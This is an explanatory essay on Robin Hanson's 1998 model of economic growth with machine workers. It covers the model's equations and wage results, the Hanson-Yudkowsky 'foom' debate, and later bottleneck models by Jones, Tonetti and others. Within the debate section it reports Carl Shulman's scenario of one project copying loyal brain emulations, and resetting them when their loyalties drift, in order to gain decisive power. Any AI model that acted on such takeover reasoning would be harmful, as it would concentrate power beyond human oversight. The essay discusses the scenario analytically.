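# Robin Hanson's 1998 model of economic growth with machine intelligence, and how it has held up

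## The 1998 model: growth and wages when machines can do human jobs

In "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", the economist Robin Hanson uses the standard tools of economic growth theory to work out what would happen to output, wages and population if machines could do human jobs cheaply enough for employers to want them. He defines machine intelligence as any machine that can replace a human worker, whether it runs ordinary programmed AI or a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to do that person's work. He concludes that the world economy could go from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, while wages fell as fast as computer prices.

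*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts with the question of how machines affect wages. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work of 1821 that machines that directly replace workers could drastically affect wages. Yet new machines since then have mostly seemed to raise demand for skilled labor, and the standard view among economists was that this would continue. A few famous economists, including John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief, disagreed, as did many people who built computers and robots. Hanson repeats their comparison with the horse, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced.

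Hanson says a machine complements workers when it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their job instead. He wanted a single model in which machines do both. Such a model would reconcile two centuries of rising wages with a forecast of collapsing wages.

Hanson (1998) announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on an internet mailing list on 30 September 1998, when he was a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. The short abstract in that message gives both main results, the jump in growth and the fall in wages. "Assuming" soon became "Given" in the title, and Hanson's web page listing his papers, *The Economics of Science Fiction*, dates the retitled version October 1998. Other writers often give a later year, so the work also appears in bibliographies as Hanson (2001), *Economic growth given machine intelligence*.

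Hanson also explains his motivation on that web page. He thought that economists who looked more than a few years ahead ignored specific technologies, and that the people who did think hard about specific future technologies knew very little social science. He proposed to apply professional economics to the assumptions of realistic science fiction. In the paper, he therefore assumes that capable machines get cheap and asks what would follow. He does cite a forecast with a date, but it comes from a separate study of long-run growth and rests on different evidence.

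### Some growth theory

Growth economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology in use. The extra output from one more unit of an input is that input's marginal product. In a competitive market, the marginal product of labor sets the wage. The usual reason, given in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), is that if one firm pays a worker less than the worker adds to output, another firm will offer more.

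Hanson begins with the Solow-Swan model, the textbook account of growth. Its technology is exogenous, meaning it improves at a rate the economist sets in advance, regardless of the rest of the economy. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told a reader on the mailing list that he chose exogenous technology so nobody could accuse him of rigging the result. Models with endogenous technology, where progress depends on what the economy produces or invests, give big accelerations much more easily, as the paper's one such variant does.

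### The simplest model

The production function is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories and roads to education. Hanson calls the exponents product shares. Each measures how strongly output responds to its input, so with α at 0.25, one percent more labor gives about a quarter of a percent more output. Because the inputs are multiplied together, more of any one raises the marginal product of all the others, which is how ordinary computers complement workers in the model.

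Machine intelligence comes in through the labor term:

L = H + U

H is human labor and U is machine labor. The model counts each machine worker as one more worker, which is a strong assumption because it means a machine is as good as a person at everything labor does.

Hanson also sets α + β + γ below 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output (with his numbers, it multiplies output by about 1.7). This keeps growth steady when it might otherwise accelerate forever. People either consume output or turn it into new capital. A unit of general capital costs one unit of output, while an ordinary computer or a machine worker costs P, which falls at a steady rate set outside the model. For simplicity, the model assumes that capital never wears out and that new capital can be used immediately.

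When is a machine worker worth buying? An investor who pays P for one gives up the interest rate I that the money could have earned elsewhere, and also holds an asset that will be cheaper next year. The yearly cost of keeping the machine is therefore

(I − P's growth rate) × P

P is falling, so its growth rate is negative and the second term adds to the cost. If P halves every two years, a machine loses value at a rate of about 35% a year, which gives buyers a reason to wait. If the interest rate is 5%, the machine has to earn around 40% of its price each year to be worth buying.

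As long as the human wage is below that yearly cost, nobody builds machine workers. U is zero and the wage is αY/H, so it rises in step with output per person. Once the wage reaches the cost, investors build machine workers until a machine earns no more than it costs. This competition keeps the wage equal to (I − P's growth rate) × P. If interest rates are steady, the wage falls as P falls.

The change is abrupt. With Hanson's numbers, wages rise 2.8% a year until a machine worker costs no more than a human one, while the cost of a machine falls 35% a year. If a machine worker now costs a thousand times a human wage, the two will be equal in about 18 years, and wages will rise throughout that time. A long record of rising wages is therefore consistent with the model and isn't evidence against it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) credits Hanson with the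 related point that rising wages would eventually make all-purpose machines profitable even if the machines never got cheaper. On Hanson's numbers, that would take about five centuries for the same thousandfold gap, so in practice the argument depends heavily on falling computer prices.

### From 4.3% to 45%

Hanson next derives how fast output grows in a steady state, when every growth rate is constant. Write g for the growth rate of output, g_A for that of general technology, n for human population growth, and d for the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers arrive,

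g = (g_A + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards

g = (g_A + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

The numerator of each fraction adds up the sources of growth from outside the model. The denominator captures reinvestment. Extra output funds extra capital, which produces still more output, and this loop is stronger when the denominator is smaller. Before the crossing, labor can grow only as fast as the human population. After it, investors can buy labor, so α moves from the slow population term to the fast computer term and also enters the reinvestment loop.

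In his example, Hanson assumes product shares of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for computers. He also assumes that population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. He calls these values conservative.

Before machine workers, the numerator is 1% for technology plus 0.4% for population plus 0.7% for computers, or about 2.1%. Dividing by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years, close to how the world economy had been growing. With machine workers, the numerator is 1% plus 0.27 times 35%, or about 10.4%, and the denominator is 0.23, which gives growth of 45% a year. Because this rate compounds continuously, output would be 57% larger after a year and would double every 18 months.

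About a factor of five in this acceleration comes from the top line and a factor of two from the bottom. The acceleration doesn't require machines smarter than people or faster research. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, classifies the model as a "linear singularity" because it only requires machines to pass the human level of economic efficiency. He adds that the transition would be even quicker if technology improved faster when the economy grew faster.

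The 45% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure precisely. Hanson shows that if the product shares are a fifth larger, and general technology improves more slowly so that today's growth rate stays about the same, the new economy grows three times as fast and doubles in less than six months.

Hanson's formulas also compare two steady states without modeling the transition between them, when changes in interest rates matter. Under the preferences he offers as an example, investors demand a return that rises one for one with growth, so the fast economy would have interest rates above 45%. Such a rise would make machine workers more expensive to own and keep wages higher for a time. Hanson allows for this when he writes that wages will fall with computer prices unless interest rates rise very rapidly. With his numbers, the rise only delays the fall in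 wages by roughly two years.

### Wages, machines and owners

The rest of the economy follows from the same equations.

| Growth per year, Hanson's baseline | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.3% (doubles in 16 years) | +45% (doubles in 18 months) |
| Human wage | +2.8% | −35% (halves in 2 years) |
| Number of computers, including machine workers | +39% | +80% (doubles in 10 months) |
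| Income per human from a fixed share of capital | +2.8% | +44% (doubles in 19 months) |

The wage equals α times output per worker, counting both humans and machines as workers. If output grows at 45% a year while the wage shrinks at 35%, the number of workers must grow at 80%, the sum of the two rates. After ten years, output would be about 90 times larger and the workforce, by then almost entirely machines, nearly 3,000 times larger. Each worker would earn about a thirtieth of the old wage.

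Hanson describes this as Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it cancels any gain in living standards. Human populations have not grown that way for some time, because children are slow to raise and people choose to have few of them. But firms could build machine workers as fast as demand for them grew. If running a machine costs less than keeping a person alive, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

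Wages fall because machine workers keep getting cheaper, not simply because they compete with people. Trammell and Korinek show this with a simplified version of the model. When technology improves machine workers and other equipment alike, wages fall toward zero. When it improves only the other equipment, growth still speeds up, though by less, and wages merely stop rising.

Low wages need not mean poor people, but readers on the mailing list immediately had trouble with this point. One asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines would be slaves. Hanson replied on 1 October that he had not, and that his results were the same either way. The paper requires only that whoever pays to create a machine worker recovers the money from its wages, either as its owner or as a lender to a free machine that starts out in debt. He granted that governments might well intervene, but said the first step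 was to work out what would happen if they did not. The next day another reader accused him of predicting poverty for all. Hanson replied that his results were consistent with either extreme, humans getting all the consumption or humans getting no more per head than a machine.

The last row of the table therefore depends on a large assumption. Humans get rich in this economy if, as a group, they keep a constant fraction of the capital, and Hanson assumes this fraction without deriving it. His equations also don't specify how humans divide the capital among themselves. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects the wealth of people who own real estate or machine-related businesses to grow about as fast as the economy, and thinks a person could live comfortably on a small part of that wealth. Anyone who owns nothing lives on the wages shown in the table,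 unless customers will pay extra for service by a real human, which the 1998 paper treats as a variation.

### Taking over jobs one by one

An economy in which computers do almost no human work until the day they can do all of it is not very believable, and Hanson says as much. His second model lets automation creep forward. It has a continuum of job types, each with a position θ between 0 and 1, and either people or computers can do any of them. The output of job type θ is

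f(θ) = a(θ)h(θ) + m(θ)

where h(θ) is the human labor in that job, m(θ) is the computer labor, and a(θ) is the number of computers it takes to match one person. Hanson lines the jobs up so that a(θ) rises with θ. The jobs then combine in the production function through the average of their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying them together. Every job complements every other, and if any substantial block of them went undone, output would collapse.

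Within a job, people and computers are pure substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does all of it. Computers do every job below a border, b, and people do every job above it. When computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

In the 2008 article, Hanson pictures this as a landscape where human jobs are the dry land, machine jobs are the sea, and the water is rising. People lose out when machines take over their jobs, but more and cheaper machine work also raises the value of the jobs left to humans. As b rises, human labor's share of product now shrinks smoothly and the share of computers grows by the same amount. The growth equation otherwise keeps its earlier form, with extra terms for the speed of this shift. Growth picks up gradually instead of jumping as it did in the simplest model.

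At the border an employer is indifferent between a person and a(b) computers. So the human wage is

a(b) × (I − P's growth rate) × P

and everything about wages comes down to a race between the two moving parts, a(b) going up and P going down. If the human advantage has a ceiling, a(b) must level off in the end, and wages then fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If the advantage grows without limit as the last jobs approach, and grows quickly enough, wages can go on rising for ever.

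Whether wages rise or fall depends on how quickly the human advantage grows at the border between human and machine jobs. With Hanson's baseline numbers and computers already doing nearly all jobs, wages rise by about 4% a year if that advantage doubles each time the share of jobs left to people halves. If it grows by a factor of only 1.4 at each halving, it still grows without limit, but wages fall by about 9% a year. Output grows at close to 45% a year in both cases, so growth could speed up without wages collapsing. Hanson has no data on how the human advantage changes across the last few jobs. In the 2008 article, he does give a reason to expect it to be roughly the same across most jobs, at least if the first cheap machine workers are brain emulations, since a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a human at most tasks.

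In Hanson's example of the middle of the transition, the human advantage is three times greater in the job three-quarters of the way up the scale than in the job a quarter of the way up. Computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by an average of 22% a year, roughly midway between the slow economy and the fast one. Machines then go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years.

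Hanson doesn't say what happens to wages in those four years, but it follows directly from the model. The price of a computer falls to a quarter of its old level, and a person at the new border is worth three times as many computers as before, so the wage falls by a quarter. Calculating from output gives the same result, since output per person rises about 2.25-fold while people do a third as many job types as before, and 2.25 divided by 3 is 0.75.

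The result in this example depends heavily on the factor of three, for which Hanson offers no evidence. If the factor is thirty and everything else stays the same, the same shift takes about eight years and wages end up about 75% higher than at the start. So even in a world heading for Hanson's ending, workers could do very well while machines took over half of all job types, provided the factor was large enough.

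The third and last model separates computer hardware from software, and raw human labor from education. Each job needs either a trained person or a machine with a program, and only the hardware falls quickly in price. A single moving border still divides human jobs from machine jobs, the growth equation has nearly the same form, and the results for wages and the machine population still hold.

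## The dispute with Yudkowsky over fixed rates of technical progress, 1998 to 2013

All three of Hanson's models fix the pace of technical progress in advance, and readers of the mailing list questioned this within a week. Doug Bailey, whom Hanson thanks in the paper, asked whether endogenous growth theory might fit an economy with AI better. On 5 October 1998 Hanson replied that it would be interesting to try. Besides his worry about seeming to rig the result, he pointed out that economists agreed less about how to model endogenous growth. Two days later he told another reader that he wanted something like a lower bound on growth, even if that made the model less realistic. So he fixed the rate as a precaution, not because he believed that technical progress is independent of the economy.

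Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the model predicted far too mild a change. People on the list used "Singularity" to mean a sudden, radical break caused by advanced technology. In mid-September Yudkowsky had contrasted a "Strong" version with a "Soft" one and sided with the Strong. On 1 October, the day after Hanson announced the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that it modeled a "Weak Singularity", which he considered improbable. Setting his own objections aside, he argued that growth this fast would shatter national economies and probably end in wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind. Hanson asked how this was an objection. He had predicted changes in growth, wages and population, and a prediction of war doesn't contradict any of them.

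Yudkowsky's real disagreement was over what drives technology. In September Hanson had pressed him for his best argument for explosive growth, and the next day Hanson quoted one from Yudkowsky's website in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson 1998). The argument was that computer speeds double every two years because researchers find ways to double them. If computers as able as people do this research, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so they finish the next two years' worth of thinking in one year and the two years' worth after that in six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power is, in theory, infinite.

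Hanson looked for signs that progress had ever responded to research effort in this way. As far as he knew, the pace of hardware improvement over the previous half century had not followed the number of people working on hardware, though he had to ask the list for figures. He also doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would make computers improve twice as fast. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress is proportional to the number of researchers, but Yudkowsky's arithmetic is about how fast each researcher thinks. An engineer who thinks twice as fast avoids the duplicated work that a thousand extra engineers might produce, but still has to wait for experiments and factories.

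### Learning by doing

The paper does include one endogenous variant, in which technology improves with experience:

A ∝ (total output so far)^φ

P ∝ (total computer use so far)^−ψ

Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89. With these values, each doubling of total past output raises general technology, A, by about 17%, and each doubling of total past computer use cuts the price of a computer, P, by about 46%. He chose both values, rather than measuring them, so that the variant would reproduce the slow economy of his baseline example before machine workers arrive.

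Steady growth is now

g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where n is human population growth and α, β and γ are the product shares of labor, general capital and computers. Population is the only source of growth left in the numerator. Everything else is feedback and sits in the denominator: more output brings more experience, which improves technology, which raises output again. With Hanson's starting values the denominator is about 0.088.

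If computers take over a little human work, so that labor's share of product falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and the computer share rises from 0.02 to 0.029, the denominator shrinks to about 0.006. Hanson reports that the doubling time then drops from 16 years to 13 months, while the same change in the model with fixed progress cuts it only to 14 years. If labor's share falls to 0.24, the denominator turns negative, no steady growth rate exists, and growth keeps accelerating.

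The 13-month doubling time is fragile because it depends on measuring learning from experience more precisely than anyone can. The values printed in the paper give 14.6 months, and the difference comes entirely from rounding φ and ψ to two decimal places. If ψ were 0.88, the doubling time at the same labor share would be more than five years, and if it were 0.90, there would be no steady growth.

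Taken literally, the variant also put the economy of 1998 on the verge of runaway growth, which would begin once computers took over about 4% of labor's share. That is at least as good a reason to doubt the chosen values as to expect an explosion. Still, the variant shows what was at stake in the argument with Yudkowsky. If technology responds strongly enough to output, Hanson's own equations produce growth much more like what Yudkowsky had in mind, instead of a steady 45%.

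### A forecast from past growth

Three days before announcing the model, Hanson wrote in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998) that the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity came from the history of economic growth. He gave this argument substantial credence but wanted a theory of why growth should jump again. His best attempt was that slow labor force growth holds the economy back, and that AI or brain emulation would remove this limit. He thought it might be worth formalizing the idea with the usual growth models, and *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* does so.

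The historical forecast doesn't depend on computers. Hanson describes the past as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, and assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. He posted a summary, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), to the list in June. The first version of the full paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), is dated that September, and he revised it repeatedly in 2000. He announced the March revision under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), and in April he called the result a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the abstract of the December version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he is more cautious and writes only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode.

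| Version | New doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| September 1998, as cited by Hanson in the growth model | One to two years | Around 2025 |
| Hanson, May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within the next century |
| Hanson, December 2000 | Days | Within the next century |
| IEEE Spectrum, June 2008 | A week to a month | Around 2075, on one comparison |

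In the May 2000 version, Hanson fits two curves to 54 estimates of world output, only two of which cover the time before 10,000 B.C. The first curve, a sum of exponentials, splits the industrial revolution into two modest accelerations of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next acceleration is like one of those, the doubling time of world output falls from 15 years to one year or four years. If it is more like the acceleration that came with farming, the doubling time falls to a few weeks.

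The second curve, which Hanson prefers, has an extra parameter for how sharply one growth mode replaces another. It treats the industrial revolution as a single slow transition, still under way, to a doubling time of 6.3 years. On this curve, each past acceleration was between about 150-fold and 240-fold. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives the doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

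The two curves miss the data by 1.8% and 1.7% on average, so they fit history about equally well. The forecast of weeks depends largely on the choice of curve and on a handful of past transitions.

Hanson's estimates for the date of the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on which past mode he uses for comparison and how he measures its length. He also tested both curves on data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred curve predicted only 22-fold because it put the full arrival of industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published in June 1998, Hanson had separately argued from the supply and demand for investment that the switch to fast growth was roughly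 a century and a half away.

In 1998 the forecast and the model seemed to support each other. The forecast gave a doubling time of one to two years and the model gave 18 months, and Hanson cited the forecast as a reason not to dismiss the model outright. By 2000 the forecast was for an economy that doubles every two weeks, which is about 40 times as fast as the model's baseline. The model can only reach that rate with much larger product shares or with technology that speeds up as the economy does.

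### The 2008 debate

The 1998 model included cheap computing and a ready supply of machine workers. By the time of the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson also argued that people improve a technology faster when more of them use and study it, so computers would improve faster than before. After that, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that progress would speed up, but disagreed about how much and about whether the gains would spread through the whole economy or be concentrated in one place.

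*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this, mostly in late 2008. In an early exchange that June, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson predicted the same one-month doubling time whether the next big innovation was a superintelligent AI or a series of drugs worth five IQ points each. Yudkowsky found a doubling time of about seven years plausible for the drugs, and thought a month was much too slow for the AI. He argued that past growth is a poor guide to a world where the inventor improves too, because in every earlier era technology had changed while the human brain that invented it stayed the same. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, and that he had never said every possible innovation would have the same effect.

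Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about "foom", a fast, local rise in one AI system's ability through self-improvement. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

In a November post called "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described the future he expected instead. Several projects race to build a brain emulation, the leader is probably no more than a year ahead, and competition spreads the technology. As in his 1998 model, the whole economy then speeds up, because fast minds benefit from Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computing power) and firms build as many of them as they need. He expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, because people would find the easy improvements first and the rest would be very hard.

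Hanson's notes to that post cite the *IEEE Spectrum* article, not the 1998 paper. Yudkowsky names the 1998 paper in his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which appears at the end of the book. He uses it as an example of an economic speedup that someone has already formalized, and warns readers not to confuse such a speedup with an intelligence explosion. So the 1998 model was part of the background to the debate, but neither side based its case on the model's equations.

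In the same report, Yudkowsky objects to simply extending Moore's Law into a world where engineers run on the chips they design, because the trend was produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. If the new engineers need 18 months for the first doubling, they need nine for the second and four and a half for the third. If this pattern continues, the doubling times add up to three years, so the series ends then.

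This holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much as the last, chips go on doubling every 18 months despite the faster engineers. If each takes one and a half times as much, the intervals still shrink, but they add up to six years instead of three. Hanson's claim that improvements get harder therefore supports steady growth only if the difficulty rises at least as fast as the engineers' speed. Yudkowsky's evidence that it rises more slowly came from evolution, which had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step, though he admitted that this was only an analogy. Hanson's evidence that improvements get harder came from his own years in AI research and from the general pattern of diminishing returns. Neither had measured how fast the difficulty rises in chip design.

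Hanson had also said that no leader could get far enough ahead to take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that copying makes a cartel easy to form. A project could scan a few loyal experts, make millions of copies that start out with identical aims, and restore them from saved versions if their loyalties drifted.

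Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united. He said that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also expected profit-seeking companies to scan people who were sane and could earn a lot, and thought such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman called it a big "if" whether companies would get to choose, since he expected governments to seize any such project before it could upend the balance of power. Hanson saw no reason why emulations should favor a single winner more than other technologies that undercut competitors on cost do.

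Shulman also sketched a growth model of a single project. Let s be the research done so far, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

and e rises with s as the software improves. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times as quick. If e rises more slowly than that, growth tails off, and if it keeps rising more quickly, growth explodes. The learning-by-doing variant has a similar knife edge, but Shulman puts it inside one organization.

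Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A project that makes emulations cheaply earns profits, but its rivals can also pay for research, so profits alone don't help it find the next improvement first. Shulman's argument holds only if the leader has software that rivals can't buy and that lets it run researchers for less than anyone else pays to hire them. It therefore depends heavily on how long the leader can keep that software secret. Hanson expected information to leak, as it had in farming and industry. Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer.

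The 1998 model can't settle this. It adds up all the machine workers in the world, whoever owns them, and assumes that every buyer pays the same price for a computer. It also assumes competition from the start, so it can't show that competition would survive. Hanson explained on the mailing list in October 1998 that he was modeling the world economy as a whole, not a contest between rival entities that the fastest-growing one wins.

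### Scoring the debate

In 2023 the forum LessWrong published *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores predictions from the debate book against what happened over the next 15 years. It puts Hanson slightly ahead, on a small sample. He was right that AI designs would converge, that improvements would spread easily between projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was a dead end, and that AI would arrive before brain emulations.

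The scorecard of the debate has no entry for growth rates or wages, but two of its items bear on the 1998 model. The importance of computing power fits Hanson's decision to build the model around falling computer prices. The order in which brain copies and ordinary AI arrive counts against the model. Its equations work for either kind of machine, but Hanson expected machines to catch up with people at most jobs at about the same time because he thought copies of human brains would come first. If ordinary AI comes first, that reason for expecting a sudden fall in wages no longer holds.

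The post leaves open whether a good AI design can do without accumulated human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games, which favors Yudkowsky's view that it can, but language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, which favors Hanson's view that it can't. The post also leaves the central question of self-improvement unscored, because in 2023 AI systems could not yet plan far ahead or act on their own to any great extent. Later reviewers on LessWrong were less sure of the verdict. One thought that the post misread the evidence in several places, and another argued that if people still dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may never have been a real forecast.

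## What growth economists have made of the argument since 2009

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that an economy full of machine workers would find buyers for its output. Martin Ford, a business owner who had written a book on automation, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, disagreed. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, he argued that rapid growth cannot coincide with collapsing wages, because wages pay for most consumer spending. He didn't think investment could fill the gap, since firms invest to sell to consumers later. He also didn't expect people to live off their shares. A share is worth what investors expect the firm to earn, so people would have to get rich from shares before they could buy the goods that made the shares valuable.

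Ford (2009), in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong*, quotes the reply from Hanson's blog. Hanson granted that extreme inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous, but he said that producers could make what the rich want, and that if a smaller fraction of income goes to labor, a larger one must go to capital. The 1998 model assumes that somebody always consumes or invests everything the economy makes. That assumption is normal for growth over decades, but it means the model can't be used to test an objection about a slump.

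Ford imagined a breakthrough that pushes unemployment to 20%, after which homeowners stop paying their mortgages. Hanson agreed that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption means falling production. Ford answered with a chart showing that American output fell short of its potential after the financial crisis. Although the chart is good evidence that demand can fail for a while, it provides no evidence that this would continue as machines got cheaper.

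Ford's argument about ownership is stronger. In Hanson's baseline, human wages fall from a quarter of output to about 0.01 percent within ten years. Hanson's answer therefore applies only to people who own capital, and he assumes that humans as a group do. Ford predicted in a web forum comment that ownership would concentrate in a shrinking elite as machines took the jobs of average people, and the model doesn't rule this out.

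Such concentration wouldn't necessarily slow growth. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages. A shift of income toward owners could therefore pay for more machines, though it could lower saving if the owners are mostly retired people running down their wealth. Ford wanted taxes to fund an income for the majority so that they could keep spending. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, his 2015 review of Ford's later book, Hanson attributed the proposal to a dislike of inequality. The case for such an income doesn't depend on the argument about demand, and is probably stronger if Hanson is right about growth, because there would be far more output to share.

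### Jobs that only people can do

In Hanson's main result, machines can take every job. In a variation, he assumes that customers value being served by a real human, so human labor keeps a 0.05 share of output instead of falling to zero. Output then grows 31% a year and doubles every 27 months, compared with every 18 months in the baseline. Wages rise with output per person, by about 30% a year. But if labor's share fell from 0.25 to 0.05 all at once, wages would first drop by four-fifths and take more than five years to recover.

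The slowdown is mild because Hanson uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. This elasticity measures how far buyers switch toward something when it gets relatively cheaper. At a value of one, they buy just enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same. Human work therefore still accounts for only 5% of total spending, even if it becomes extremely scarce compared with machine work.

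Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach a much stricter limit by setting the elasticity below one. Let b be the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the stock of capital and L the number of workers. Output is then

Y = A [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

The first term in the brackets is machine work and the second is human work. Because ρ is negative, the first term shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on the human tasks. Machine-made goods become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to whatever is still hard to improve. William Baumol described this "cost disease" in 1967, after noticing that slow-improving services took up a growing share of the economy.

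Suppose that only people can do 5% of tasks and they never get any better at them, while machines do a million times as much of everything else. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with constant returns, output rises about 500,000-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, it can't rise fourfold, however many machines there are. Hanson's production function rules out this ceiling, so his 27-month figure doesn't test whether bottlenecks matter.

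Aghion and colleagues also had a historical reason for departing from Cobb-Douglas. They build on Joseph Zeira's 1998 model and on later work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Zeira had independently reached one of Hanson's results, that automation raises long-run growth because machines can be accumulated and workers can't. But in Zeira's model each newly automated task also moves income from labor to capital, so continued automation should raise both capital's share and the growth rate. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Hanson's model of gradual automation has the same difficulty. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as Aghion and colleagues assume, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks can be automated every year while growth stays steady and workers keep earning about two-thirds of income, even when they do almost none of the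 tasks.

### How tight are the bottlenecks?

The most recent attempt to measure this limit, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), resembles Hanson's second model, though its review of earlier work doesn't mention him. It also gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and let machines improve through research, which machines gradually take over as well.

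By their estimate, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. That is hard to reconcile with each task having a fixed share of income. The automation figures are the weak point, because they come from asking ChatGPT to judge long lists of tasks year by year. The economists estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

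Jones and Tonetti then estimate how much infinitely productive machines would raise output. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and with an elasticity of one half, unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18% at their elasticity of 0.3.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't move to other tasks. If all the resources used in the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones and were equally productive there, the 18% would become nearly 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) include this kind of reallocation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They find that automating 90% of tasks could raise output 100-fold at an elasticity of one half, compared with tenfold under Jones and Tonetti's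 method. Retraining and moving people takes time, so the smaller figures are a better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to later years.

The two papers also disagree about the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a study of the American economy, and think bottlenecks would prevent a massive rise in output only if the elasticity were below about one-third. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is just under that threshold. But Erdil and Besiroglu's range describes substitution between capital and labor, and firms can substitute capital for labor by automating more tasks. The elasticity between tasks excludes this and could well be lower, so the range doesn't show that 0.3 is too low.

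Jones and Tonetti simulate their model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines go on improving as they have in private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. So if machines can eventually do everything, growth ends up well above Hanson's 45%, even with tight bottlenecks.

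Even the slower version ends up at a high rate. Its long-run growth in output per person is

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly new ideas feed back into more output and more ideas. This has the same shape as Hanson's learning-by-doing variant, and much the same fragility. With n at 1% and their Φ of 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. At 0.90 it would be 9%.

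An AI optimist would dispute basing both speeds on history. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once machines have removed the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the large gains.

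*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports that Jones supports his caution with the history of computing. A desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. In Hanson's model, with a product share of 0.02, 100 million times as much computing raises output by about 45% before any reinvestment, so this history doesn't favor either model. The two models differ in what they predict when machines do most jobs and people still do a few.

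### Doubling every input

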